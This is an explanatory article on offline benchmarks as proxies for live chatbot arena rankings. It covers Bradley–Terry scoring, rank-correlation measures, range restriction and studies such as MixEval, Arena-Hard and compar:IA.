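# Offline proxies for live chatbot arenas: how well fixed test sets predict crowd-sourced rankings

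## Live arenas and the case for an offline substitute

A live arena is a public website that ranks chatbots by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into one score per chatbot. An offline proxy is meant to predict that ranking using a fixed set of prompts and an automatic scoring rule instead of visitors. A developer can run it in hours for a few dollars. In 2024, proxy makers reported correlations with the human ranking above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. Studies from 2026 that compare strong, closely matched models often report much lower values. Both the proxies and the way a live arena produces its ranking help explain these lower values.

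The best-known live arena opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their collective LMSYS. LMSYS announced the arena's move to its own site in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). Its organisers later turned it into a company called LMArena, as McKay reported in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, and the company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. On November 22, 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Arena (2026) counted more than 82 million votes by June across all its leaderboards, which also rank image, video and coding models.

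### What happens in a battle

In a battle, a visitor enters a prompt, two models answer it, and the visitor gives a verdict. The site suggests no prompts because, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chatbot Arena*, the founders' account of the platform, free input attracts more people and yields questions closer to real use. They ask visitors to choose between two answers because thousands of strangers will never share one grading scale. Visitors can vote at once or keep chatting with both models until they prefer one. They can also declare a tie or mark both answers as bad.

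The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Later votes on the same pair do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The site draws two new models for the next answer, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). The organisers also filter out conversations in which the name of a model or its maker appears.

The site chooses which models to pair. In the early design, Chiang and colleagues favoured the pair whose next vote would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In a simulation fitted to 213,576 real votes, this reduced the number of votes needed to estimate pairwise win rates from 6,800 to 4,400, but the number needed for the final scores fell only from 17,200 to 16,400. In 2025, LMArena showed the best and newest models more often, to please visitors and to get stable scores for new models quickly. The current policy, described in Arena's *Live and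 Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, gives public models roughly equal chances of being shown, with adjustments, and reweights the votes so that uneven pairing does not bias the scores.

### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena began with the Elo system from chess, which updates both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits human players, whose skill changes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained that it suits chatbots less because most models stay the same from one vote to the next, and the organisers have every vote, so they can fit them all at once and ignore their order.

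They switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assigns each model $i$ a single strength $\theta_i$. The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

The fit finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 battles against B. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and the best estimate of the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. If B beats C by the same margin, the odds multiply to 2.25, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. Chaining comparisons this way makes it possible to rank hundreds of models with a few thousand votes per model. It also assumes that one number is enough to describe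 each model's strength, which may not hold if, say, one model is better at code and another at poetry.

For display, arenas move the strengths onto the Elo scale. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which applies the same method to things that models build, gives the conversion in full:

$$R_i = 1000+\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta_i, \qquad P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

The result, $R_i$, is the Arena score. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call the rescaling "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, and the constant 1000 is arbitrary because only differences between scores matter. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles. The published text scores also correct for answer length and formatting, an adjustment known as style control.

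On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520. Carbon should therefore win about 51 of every 100 battles against Argon, since $1/(1 + 10^{-7/400}) \approx 0.51$. Against the fifteenth-place model, which had 1493 points, Carbon's expected share is only 55%. In December 2023, by LMSYS's figures, GPT-4-Turbo led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 105 points, which corresponds to an expected share of 65%.

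How firm such scores are depends on the number of votes. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest on a Chinese technology site, lists them beside the confidence intervals for the same week:

| Model | Arena score | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |

The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. Carbon's true score could plausibly lie anywhere from 1517 to 1537 and Argon's from 1515 to 1525, so the ranges overlap. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst positions the intervals allow. On the rounded figures, Carbon could be anywhere from first to third and Argon from first to fourth. A week earlier, the lead was four points, according to the previous issue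 of the digest, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) of November 16.

If votes are independent, it would take about 9,500 battles between these two models alone to distinguish a 51% vote share from an even split at the usual 95% confidence level. That is more than twice the number of votes Carbon had collected against all opponents combined.

### Why developers want a substitute

Arena lists a new model only once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. By the square-root rule, 1,000 votes leave an interval of about 20 points either way, wide enough to cover most of the top fifteen. Narrowing that interval can take weeks. Gemini 4 Argon entered the text leaderboard on September 30, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), and took until late November to reach 27,193 votes and an interval of ±5.

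That pace is tolerable for a finished product but too slow for a team that saves a new checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model in training, every few days and wants to know whether it is better than the last. Measuring twenty checkpoints as precisely as Argon was measured would take more than half a million votes. Developers can submit unreleased models under an anonymous label, and Arena permits several variants of one model, but only within its system's limits. Arena also sells evaluation by its voters. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put the revenue at an annual rate of $100 million, from customers who pay by use.

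Conditions in a live arena are also hard to hold constant. In 2023 LMSYS found the March version of GPT-4 almost 50 points ahead of the June version, a surprising result for an update. Visitors may have preferred the older model, or the prompts and voting habits may have changed, since LMSYS had removed the March version just as it added the June one. To find out, the organisers had to bring the old model back and collect new votes.

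Arena has also changed the mix of prompts deliberately. In March 2026 it began to turn a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it added those votes to the leaderboards. The new battles have longer and harder prompts and more coding. They also introduced two biases that the statisticians had to remove. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model gained an advantage when a model from the same maker had written the earlier part of the conversation. Scores can also change without new votes, as some did in January 2026 when the company applied its bad-data filters more consistently.

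Outsiders cannot rerun a live arena. LMSYS (2024) promised to release a fifth of the votes from time to time, and Arena still publishes only a portion of its data. Outsiders can use LMArena's open-source code to repeat the calculations on the published votes, but repeating the experiment would require the same visitors, judging as they did before, and models that the companies have in many cases switched off. A fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule avoids these problems. Two laboratories can run it a year apart and, if they keep the same judge and settings, attribute a difference in the result to the models.

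### What a fixed test gives up

Chiang and colleagues built Chatbot Arena because they thought fixed tests were failing. They complained that the usual test questions were closed, unlike the open-ended requests people make of a chatbot, many of which have no definitive right answer to score against. They also worried about contamination, because once a test is public, its questions end up in training data and a model can score well by memorising them.

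Measured contamination in the arena is low. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covered 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and converted each prompt into a vector representing its meaning, so that similar prompts lie close together. About 75% of each day's prompts had no close match on any earlier day, and fewer than 1% matched a question in a popular benchmark. Much of the repetition was harmless, such as greetings or one visitor trying the same question on several pairs of models. The data are two years old and the similarity threshold was a judgement call, but memorising answers is clearly a poor strategy when most prompts are new. Developers could still tune their models to the crowd's taste, and Arena shares conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tests.

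The claim that a live arena captures real use is weaker. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations in their data were in English. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* classed 37% of prompts as hard, 12% as creative writing and 7% as mathematics. These prompts are a broad sample of what people ask on a site for comparing chatbots, but a hospital or a law firm would send different ones.

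Arena voters also do not all share the same preferences. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, reanalysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models and found that nearly two-thirds of the decisive votes cancelled each other out. Much of that cancellation is expected, since two equally good models split their votes evenly. The differences between language groups are stronger evidence. Votes grouped by language separated the models far more sharply than votes grouped at random, and Grok-4, among the top five overall, came last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages. The smallest groups had only 50 votes, so the most extreme reversals deserve some doubt. Still, a proxy built from English prompts is meant to reproduce an average over several groups of voters, some of which its prompts do not sample.

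Voters also make mistakes. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of battles without seeing the models' names, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters in 73% to 83% of cases and with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to voters who overlooked factual errors. A proxy that catches those errors will sometimes be right when it disagrees with the arena, but judging it by its correlation with the arena's ranking counts that disagreement against it.

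A proxy still cannot fully replace human votes, because they are what it is meant to predict. Someone has to keep collecting votes, if only to supply the reference ranking, the human ranking against which developers check the proxy. A check against old votes provides little evidence of how well the proxy ranks models released since.

### Known answers and judge models

There are two kinds of offline proxy. Tests with known answers, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects) and GSM-8K (school mathematics problems), mark each response right or wrong. They measure ability, so they predict human preference only to the extent that people prefer the more capable model. Tests with a judge model, such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, give chatbots open-ended prompts and have another language model score the answers or pick the better of two. These tests are closer to the arena. *From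 Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), for instance, uses the same Bradley–Terry fit whether the verdicts come from humans or a judge model.

Either kind of proxy can fail in four ways. Its prompts may be easier or narrower than what visitors to the arena ask. Its scoring may reward things voters do not care about, or miss things they do. It often compares every model with a single fixed opponent, whereas an arena uses many, and a model that does well against that opponent may do less well against the rest. Finally, the measure of its agreement with the human ranking can mislead even when the other parts are sound, because a proxy tested on forty models of very unequal strength can have a high correlation while putting the top ten in almost random order.

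## Measuring agreement between two rankings

A proxy can score well on one measure of agreement with a live arena and badly on another. Most proxy makers report one of three correlations. Each equals 1 for perfect agreement, lies near 0 when the two rankings are unrelated, and equals −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other.

The Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

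Here $x_i$ is the human score of model $i$, $y_i$ is its proxy score, and the bars mark averages. The value depends on the distances between scores, so a single model far below the rest on both scales can make it high even if the other models fall in a different order on each scale.

The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the models' positions in the two rankings. Without ties it simplifies to

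$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two positions and $n$ is the number of models.

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of models. If the two rankings order $C$ pairs alike and $D$ pairs differently, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Nine models form 36 pairs. If a proxy reverses 2 of them, Kendall's tau is (34 − 2)/36, or 0.89. With 6 reversed pairs, tau is 0.67. With 15, it is 0.17, although the proxy still orders 21 of the 36 pairs correctly.

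The three scales are not interchangeable. When two pairs among nine models are reversed, Kendall's tau is 0.89, while the Spearman correlation is 0.97 if two separate pairs of neighbours have swapped places and 0.95 if one model has moved two places. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks and found that Pearson values were typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall values for the same data. Some researchers nevertheless apply the same threshold, such as 0.8, to both.

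### Measures that include uncertainty

None of these correlations accounts for the uncertainty in either ranking. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes three measures that do, and introduces Arena-Hard, a proxy that uses Chatbot Arena prompts and a judge model.

Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals on a benchmark do not overlap. It is calculated without human votes, so a proxy could separate every pair and still rank every pair in the wrong order. Requiring that intervals not overlap is also a strict test. If two scores each have a 95% interval of ±3, the intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 6, but a gap of about 4.2 is statistically significant if the errors are independent.

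Agreement with confidence compares the proxy's ranking with the arena's human ranking. A pair of models scores +1 if both the proxy and the arena separate them and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. The measure is the average score over all pairs.

The pair rank Brier score rewards justified confidence. Li and colleagues resample the prompts many times, recompute each model's score, and estimate from the variation the probability $\hat P_{ij}$ that model $i$ is worse than model $j$. They then compare it with the human ranking:

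$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\{i,j\}}\left(\hat P_{ij}-O_{ij}\right)^2$$

$O_{ij}$ is 1 if the arena ranks $i$ below $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of pairs. Lower scores are better. A proxy that gives every pair a probability of 50% scores 0.25. For each pair, a prediction made with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if the order is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while one made with 60% confidence adds 0.16 or 0.36.

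An invented example shows how these measures can separate two proxies that have the same correlation. The proxy scores are win rates in percent.

| Model | Arena score | Proxy X | Proxy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1300 ± 8 | 69 ± 3 | 74 ± 3 |
| B | 1290 ± 8 | 70 ± 3 | 66 ± 3 |
| C | 1250 ± 8 | 55 ± 3 | 44 ± 3 |
| D | 1210 ± 8 | 40 ± 3 | 52 ± 3 |

Proxy X reverses A and B, which the arena itself cannot separate. Proxy Y reverses C and D, which the arena separates clearly. Treating the errors as independent and normally distributed gives these results:

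| Measure | Proxy X | Proxy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Separability | 83% | 100% |
| Agreement with confidence | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Proxy Y has the higher separability and is the worse proxy, because it is confident about a pair it gets wrong.

MT-Bench's problem, by contrast, was that it could confidently separate few pairs of models. On 20 leading models of April 2024, Li and colleagues measured a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with Chatbot Arena, so MT-Bench's order was roughly right. But its separability was only 22.6%, so for more than three-quarters of the pairs a developer could not have told which model was ahead. They also reported an agreement with confidence of 26.6%, which is impossible under their own definition because an average over all pairs cannot exceed the share of pairs that the benchmark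 separates. They must have averaged over fewer pairs, perhaps only those that the arena separated.

### Why close models lower the correlation

A proxy ranks models less reliably when they are close together, because its errors do not shrink with the gaps between them. A proxy that is typically off by the equivalent of 20 Arena points can still put models spread over 200 points in roughly the right order. But the top ten models on Arena's text leaderboard of November 22, 2026 were within 26 points of each other, so 20-point errors would scramble their order.

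Psychometricians know this problem as range restriction. Entrance exams, for example, predict grades less well among admitted students than they would among all applicants, because the students with the lowest exam scores are missing. Suppose a proxy's score is a straight-line function of the human score plus random scatter. In a wide set of models with correlation $r$, the line accounts for a share $r^2$ of the variance in proxy scores and the scatter for $1-r^2$. Now keep only models of similar strength, so that the standard deviation of the human scores falls to a fraction $u$ of what it was. The part due to the line shrinks by $u^2$ and the scatter stays the same. The correlation in the narrower set is therefore

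$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.95$ and $u = 0.3$, the numerator is 0.285 and the denominator 0.423, so $r'$ is about 0.67. Other values are:

| Correlation in the wide set | u = 0.5 | u = 0.3 | u = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The last column is realistic for today's leaders. The scores of Arena's top ten have a standard deviation of about 9 points, compared with about 58 for models spread evenly over 200 points, so $u$ is about 0.15. A proxy with a correlation of 0.95 on the wider set should therefore have a correlation of only about 0.42 on the top ten. A drop that large between a 2024 study and a 2026 study does not necessarily mean the proxy has become worse.

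The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same slope and scatter throughout the range, and that the models were selected based on their human scores. If the strongest models all score near the maximum on a proxy, the line flattens at the top and the correlation falls further than the formula predicts. The formula is also meant for Pearson correlations, so it is only a rough guide for Spearman correlations.

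Perlitz and colleagues confirmed the general effect by comparing pairs of benchmarks on sets of models with neighbouring ranks and on random sets of the same size. Average agreement was lower for the neighbouring models, and the gap widened as the sets became smaller. When they divided the models by strength, the average tau was just under 0.5 among the weakest, below 0.2 in the middle and about 0.3 at the top. The weakest models also had the most widely spread scores, so range restriction would predict their higher agreement. The spread does not explain why agreement was lower in the middle than at the top.

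The choice of models can greatly affect the measured agreement. Perlitz and colleagues found a tau of 0.87 between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena on 20 randomly chosen models. Li and colleagues found 0.64 on 20 leading models, which means that MT-Bench and the Arena ordered about 34 of the 190 pairs differently. The two groups used data from a few months apart, and Li and colleagues counted only English votes, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

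### Few models, wide intervals

Many validation studies compare only 6 to 20 models. A standard way to see how uncertain such a correlation is starts with Fisher's transformation, which converts $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.9$ and ten models, $z$ is 1.47 and its standard error is 0.38. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to $r$ gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.98.

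| Models compared | 95% interval for r = 0.9 | 95% interval for r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 to 0.99 | −0.41 to 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.21 to 0.82 |

If one study reports a correlation of 0.9 and another 0.6, each on its own ten models, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. With 20 models each, it would do so about one time in forty. Such gaps are probably more common than these figures suggest, because the figures assume that the models are independent draws, and models from the same company often share training data and style.

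Adding prompts makes each model's proxy score more precise, but it does not remove the uncertainty that comes from comparing only a few models. Perlitz and colleagues found that with small sets of models, the choice of models alone gave tau a standard deviation of up to 0.25. Tau between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models were compared. They recommend using at least ten models, picked at random from the whole range of strength, and reporting separate results for sets of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. The separate results matter more to a developer working on a leading model, because a random selection from the whole range mostly tests whether the proxy can tell strong models from weak ones.

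A high correlation on known models can also come from tuning. Proxy makers choose the prompts, judge and scoring instructions, and they can see which choices best match the existing human ranking. Suppose they try ten versions on 20 models, and each version has a true correlation of 0.85. If the versions' errors were independent, the best one would show a correlation of about 0.93 on average, by luck. In practice the versions share models and usually prompts, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. It is fairer to fix every choice first and then test on models released afterwards.

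Even with a genuine correlation of 0.95, the predicted score for a single new model can be far off. The typical error is the standard deviation of the human scores times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. With a standard deviation of 58 points, that is 18 points, or a 95% range of about ±35, which is wider than the spread of scores across Arena's top ten.

### The choice of reference

Agreement also depends on which human ranking the proxy is compared with, and that choice can change which proxy looks better. Li and colleagues compared MT-Bench and length-controlled AlpacaEval with two rankings from Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval agreed more closely with the ordinary English ranking (a tau of 0.78, versus 0.64 for MT-Bench), but MT-Bench agreed more closely with a style-controlled ranking based on hard English prompts (0.78, versus 0.71 for AlpacaEval).

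The differences grow when the reference is another benchmark. Perlitz and colleagues found that an earlier AlpacaEval ranking had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are meant to measure general chatbot quality. They suggest using the models' average win rates across all suitable benchmarks as the reference. They also advise against fixed thresholds. A benchmark passes their test if its agreement with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below what other benchmarks achieve. Together with a larger random selection of models, these rules cut the standard deviation of their agreement results from 0.31 to 0.10. They built the procedure into a Python package, BenchBench.

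An average of benchmarks is a poor substitute for human votes if the benchmarks share a flaw. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) analyzed 56 benchmarks and found that two benchmarks' both being scored by a judge model predicted the similarity of their results better than their measuring the same concept did. The finding held when the researchers used a different judge. Two judge-based proxies may therefore agree because their judges give high scores to the same kinds of answers, regardless of what human voters prefer.

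### The ceiling set by the voters

Vote noise limits how closely any proxy can be expected to match a human ranking. If a fraction $k$ of the variance in the arena's scores reflects real differences between models, the highest expected correlation, even for a perfect proxy, is $\sqrt{k}$. For models spread over 200 points with intervals of ±10, this limit is above 0.99. For a group as close as Arena's current top ten, it is about 0.96 if every interval is ±5 and about 0.81 if every interval is ±10. A proxy may exceed the limit by luck on a particular set of models. Any noise in the proxy's own scores lowers the expected correlation further.

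More votes would raise this ceiling but would not remove the disagreements between language groups, which *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found in about 136,000 LMArena votes from 2025.

Separate arenas provide a larger test. The French government opened compar:IA to the public in October 2024. According to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026), the arena had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and 89% of its data was in French. Users need no account, and many come through schools and universities, which may be why science and education make up about a third of the prompts.

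Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, compared compar:IA's ranking with LMArena's ranking of July 2026. The Spearman correlation was 0.79 on the 49 models they could match, with an interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.88 by Fisher's method. Language does not seem to explain the disagreement between the rankings, since the correlation with LMArena's ranking from French conversations alone was 0.78, although on only 40 models. Adjusting compar:IA's scores for formatting made no clear difference either. The correlation between compar:IA and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was almost as high, at 0.75 on 32 models, though the sets of models differ and the intervals are wide.

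A proxy that correlates at 0.95 with LMArena matches it more closely than another crowd of human voters does. It models LMArena's voters well but may be less reliable for other voters. If LMArena and compar:IA correlate at 0.79, the proxy's correlation with compar:IA on the same models could mathematically be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.94.

The gap looks even wider for SEAL Showdown, an arena run by the data company Scale AI. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally asks registered users whether they prefer the next answer from their current model or from a rival. Most prompts are conversational, and only 12% concern coding. Scale published scores for 13 models in September 2025 but no correlation with LMArena. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from that autumn orders 29 of the 78 pairs differently, which gives a tau of about 0.24 and a Spearman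 correlation of about 0.35. With 13 models, the interval for the Spearman correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.76, and the two leaderboards' dates and some model versions do not match exactly.

Part of the gap between the two arenas comes from Scale's statistical adjustments rather than from voters. Scale adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. It includes loading time because its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and this adjustment lowers the scores of slow models. In the published ranks, excluding ties, the two arenas order 21 pairs of models differently with Scale's adjustments and 14 without them.

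In a later post, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort ranked joint last of 22 entries both with and without the adjustments, while LMArena ranked it joint second. Scale suspected that interrupting ordinary conversations might have caused the low ranking, so it asked annotators to write prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with 12 other models. GPT-5 still lost most of its battles against 11 of them.

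## Test sets with known answers

Scores on a test set with known answers don't reflect the tone, length or layout of a response, all of which can sway a voter in a live arena. Accuracy can still predict votes, because a model that does well on exam questions usually also writes better code and clearer explanations.

### Why accuracy should predict votes at all

Benchmarks on different subjects rank models in much the same order. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the results of 156 models on ten common benchmarks using factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. If voters reward this general ability, any test that measures it will correlate with their votes.

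A simple model shows how strong the correlation should be. Let $\lambda$ be the correlation between one test and general ability, and $b$ the correlation between Arena scores and general ability. If the test and the votes have nothing else in common, they correlate at $\lambda b$. An average of $k$ such tests does better, because the quirks of the individual tests partly cancel out:

$$r = b\,\sqrt{\frac{k\lambda^2}{k\lambda^2+1-\lambda^2}}$$

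If $\lambda^2 = 0.75$, as in the factor analysis, and we assume $b = 0.9$, one test should correlate with the arena at 0.78 and the average of ten at 0.89. Adding more tests cannot raise the correlation above $b$, because the rest of the variation in votes comes from things the tests do not measure.

Range restriction applies here too, so the correlation should be weaker among the top models. A single factor would probably also explain less than 75% of the variance among the top ten, because the 156 models behind that figure include both weak and strong ones.

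### MixEval

The best-known proxy of this kind is MixEval, by Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024). They argued that standard benchmarks are graded fairly but contain the wrong questions, so they set out to choose benchmark questions that resemble what people really ask.

Ni and colleagues began by mining queries from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Vicuna 33B, an open model, picked out about 20,000 passages that looked like user queries, and GPT-4 labelled them more accurately. The researchers then trained Vicuna on GPT-4's labels and used it to find two million queries in the archive. Finally, GPT-4 Turbo removed false hits and queries that involved anything other than text.

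Next, they matched each query to the most similar question in a pool of 18 benchmarks, using vectors to compare meanings and subject to a length limit. The models answer only the benchmark questions, not the web queries used to select them. The resulting test has 4,000 questions, of which about 31% come from TriviaQA (trivia), 21% from MMLU and 12% from DROP (reading comprehension).

Leading models scored about 88% on this mixture, so Ni and colleagues extracted a harder set of 1,000 questions, MixEval-Hard. They measured a question's difficulty by adding up the overall accuracies of the models that got it wrong, so questions that strong models missed counted as harder. They then sampled difficult questions more often, while keeping the mix of topics close to the original.

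GPT-3.5 Turbo grades each response against an answer key rather than deciding which of two responses is better. For a multiple-choice question, it extracts the option the tested model chose, and for an open question, it compares the response with the reference answers and gives a score between 0 and 1.

Ni and colleagues compared MixEval and MixEval-Hard scores with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard of May 1, 2024. Across 31 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus down to small open models, the Spearman correlation was 0.93 for MixEval and 0.96 for MixEval-Hard. The benchmark is known for the 0.96 figure, which has a confidence interval of 0.92 to 0.98 by Fisher's method.

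Ni and colleagues later listed both scores for 34 models beside the Arena scores of May 27, 2024. Recalculating the Spearman correlation from that list, for all the models and for two narrower groups, gives:

| Models, by Arena rank | Range of Arena scores | MixEval | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 360 points | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 1st to 10th | 109 points | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 11th to 22nd | 54 points | 0.30 | 0.78 |

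The ordinary version of MixEval predicts Arena rankings much less well once the weak models are removed. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o scored within one percentage point of each other on it, and Qwen-Max came fourth among the top ten although voters had put it ninth. MixEval-Hard, which uses harder questions, fixed most of these problems. But the top ten of May 2024 were spread over 109 Arena points, about four times the 26-point spread of the top ten in November 2026, so even the 0.92 correlation is weak evidence of how well MixEval-Hard would rank today's leaders.

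#### What the matching contributed

Ni and colleagues credited the close agreement to their choice of questions. As evidence, they compared each benchmark's correlation with the arena before and after matching:

| Benchmark | Original | Matched questions only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| TriviaQA | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| BoolQ | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| SIQA | −0.17 | 0.60 |

This comparison changes several things at once. For the original benchmarks, Ni and colleagues took scores from public leaderboards, which covered only 17 or 18 of the arena's models and often used prompts with worked examples. For the matched questions, they ran the models themselves, without examples, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade the responses. The BoolQ result is particularly suspicious because its yes/no questions already came from Google searches. Matching them to web queries should have made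 little difference, yet the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.90. The differences in models, prompts and grading probably account for part of that rise.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of the matching. Ni and colleagues kept MixEval's proportions but drew the questions within each benchmark at random. This version agreed with the arena much less closely than MixEval did, and hardly better than a version with equal numbers of questions from every benchmark. So almost all of the gain came from choosing individual questions rather than from changing the weights of whole benchmarks. It is less clear why those questions work better. Ni and colleagues suspect that difficulty matters as well as topic, because the easy half of ARC, a school science test, correlates with the arena at 0.58 and the hard half at 0.85, though the two cover similar topics.

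A mixture of test questions does not have to copy the arena's prompts to predict its rankings. MixEval imitates ordinary web queries, which Ni and colleagues found less technical than the arena's prompts. This fits the idea that a good known-answer test works mainly by measuring general ability.

Ni and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The MixEval scores of base models correlated at 0.95 with those of their chat versions, which shows that the scores are largely insensitive to chatbot training. That training shapes tone, helpfulness and layout, so if two models differ mainly in it, MixEval is unlikely to predict which one voters will prefer. Ni and colleagues inferred from the correlation that the earlier training may matter more to human voters than the chatbot training, but the result doesn't support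 this because voters never saw the base models.

### Simpler predictors

MMLU alone predicts arena rankings fairly well. Ni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83, but with only 18 models the interval is 0.59 to 0.94, so the data cannot rule out that MMLU predicts the rankings about as well as MixEval.

In *Project MPG*, also published as *Chatbot Arena Estimate*, Spangher, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to predict arena rankings better than MMLU does, using far fewer questions. They grouped short tests from several benchmarks into factual recall, problem solving and sensitivity to social bias. For each test, they turned the counts of right and wrong answers into a probability distribution for the model's true accuracy. They then pooled simulated answers drawn from these distributions, first by group and then overall, to give each model one score with an uncertainty interval.

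| Comparison with Chatbot Arena | Pearson correlation of scores | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Project MPG | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| MMLU | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Spangher and colleagues emphasised the first column, where their test does best. The second column, where MMLU does best, matters more to a developer who wants to know which model is ahead. A few outlying models may account for the high Pearson value.

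The sample is also small, and its exact size is unclear. Spangher and colleagues give the number of models as 13 in one place and 14 in another. Their p-value for the rank correlation of 0.69 is consistent with 13 models, but their p-value for the correlation of 0.92 is consistent with only nine or ten. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, the two correlations were calculated on different sets of models. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.69 runs from 0.22 to 0.90.

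Developers working in languages other than English often have only translated tests. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024) used the translation service DeepL to translate five benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, into 20 languages. They compared average accuracy with Chatbot Arena scores computed separately from the conversations in each language. The comparison covers 17 open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and only languages with enough votes to distinguish at least half of the models' ranks.

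| Language | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Portuguese | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| German | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| French | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| English | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Italian | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Czech | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Five of the seven translated versions have a higher Pearson correlation than the English original, so translation evidently did not ruin the tests. The correlations may be higher because some open models are very weak in Polish or Portuguese and so fail the test and lose the votes, which widens the range of ability. However, the differences between languages are uncertain because only 17 models were compared. The Pearson interval runs from 0.36 to 0.89 for English and from 0.12 to 0.83 for Czech.

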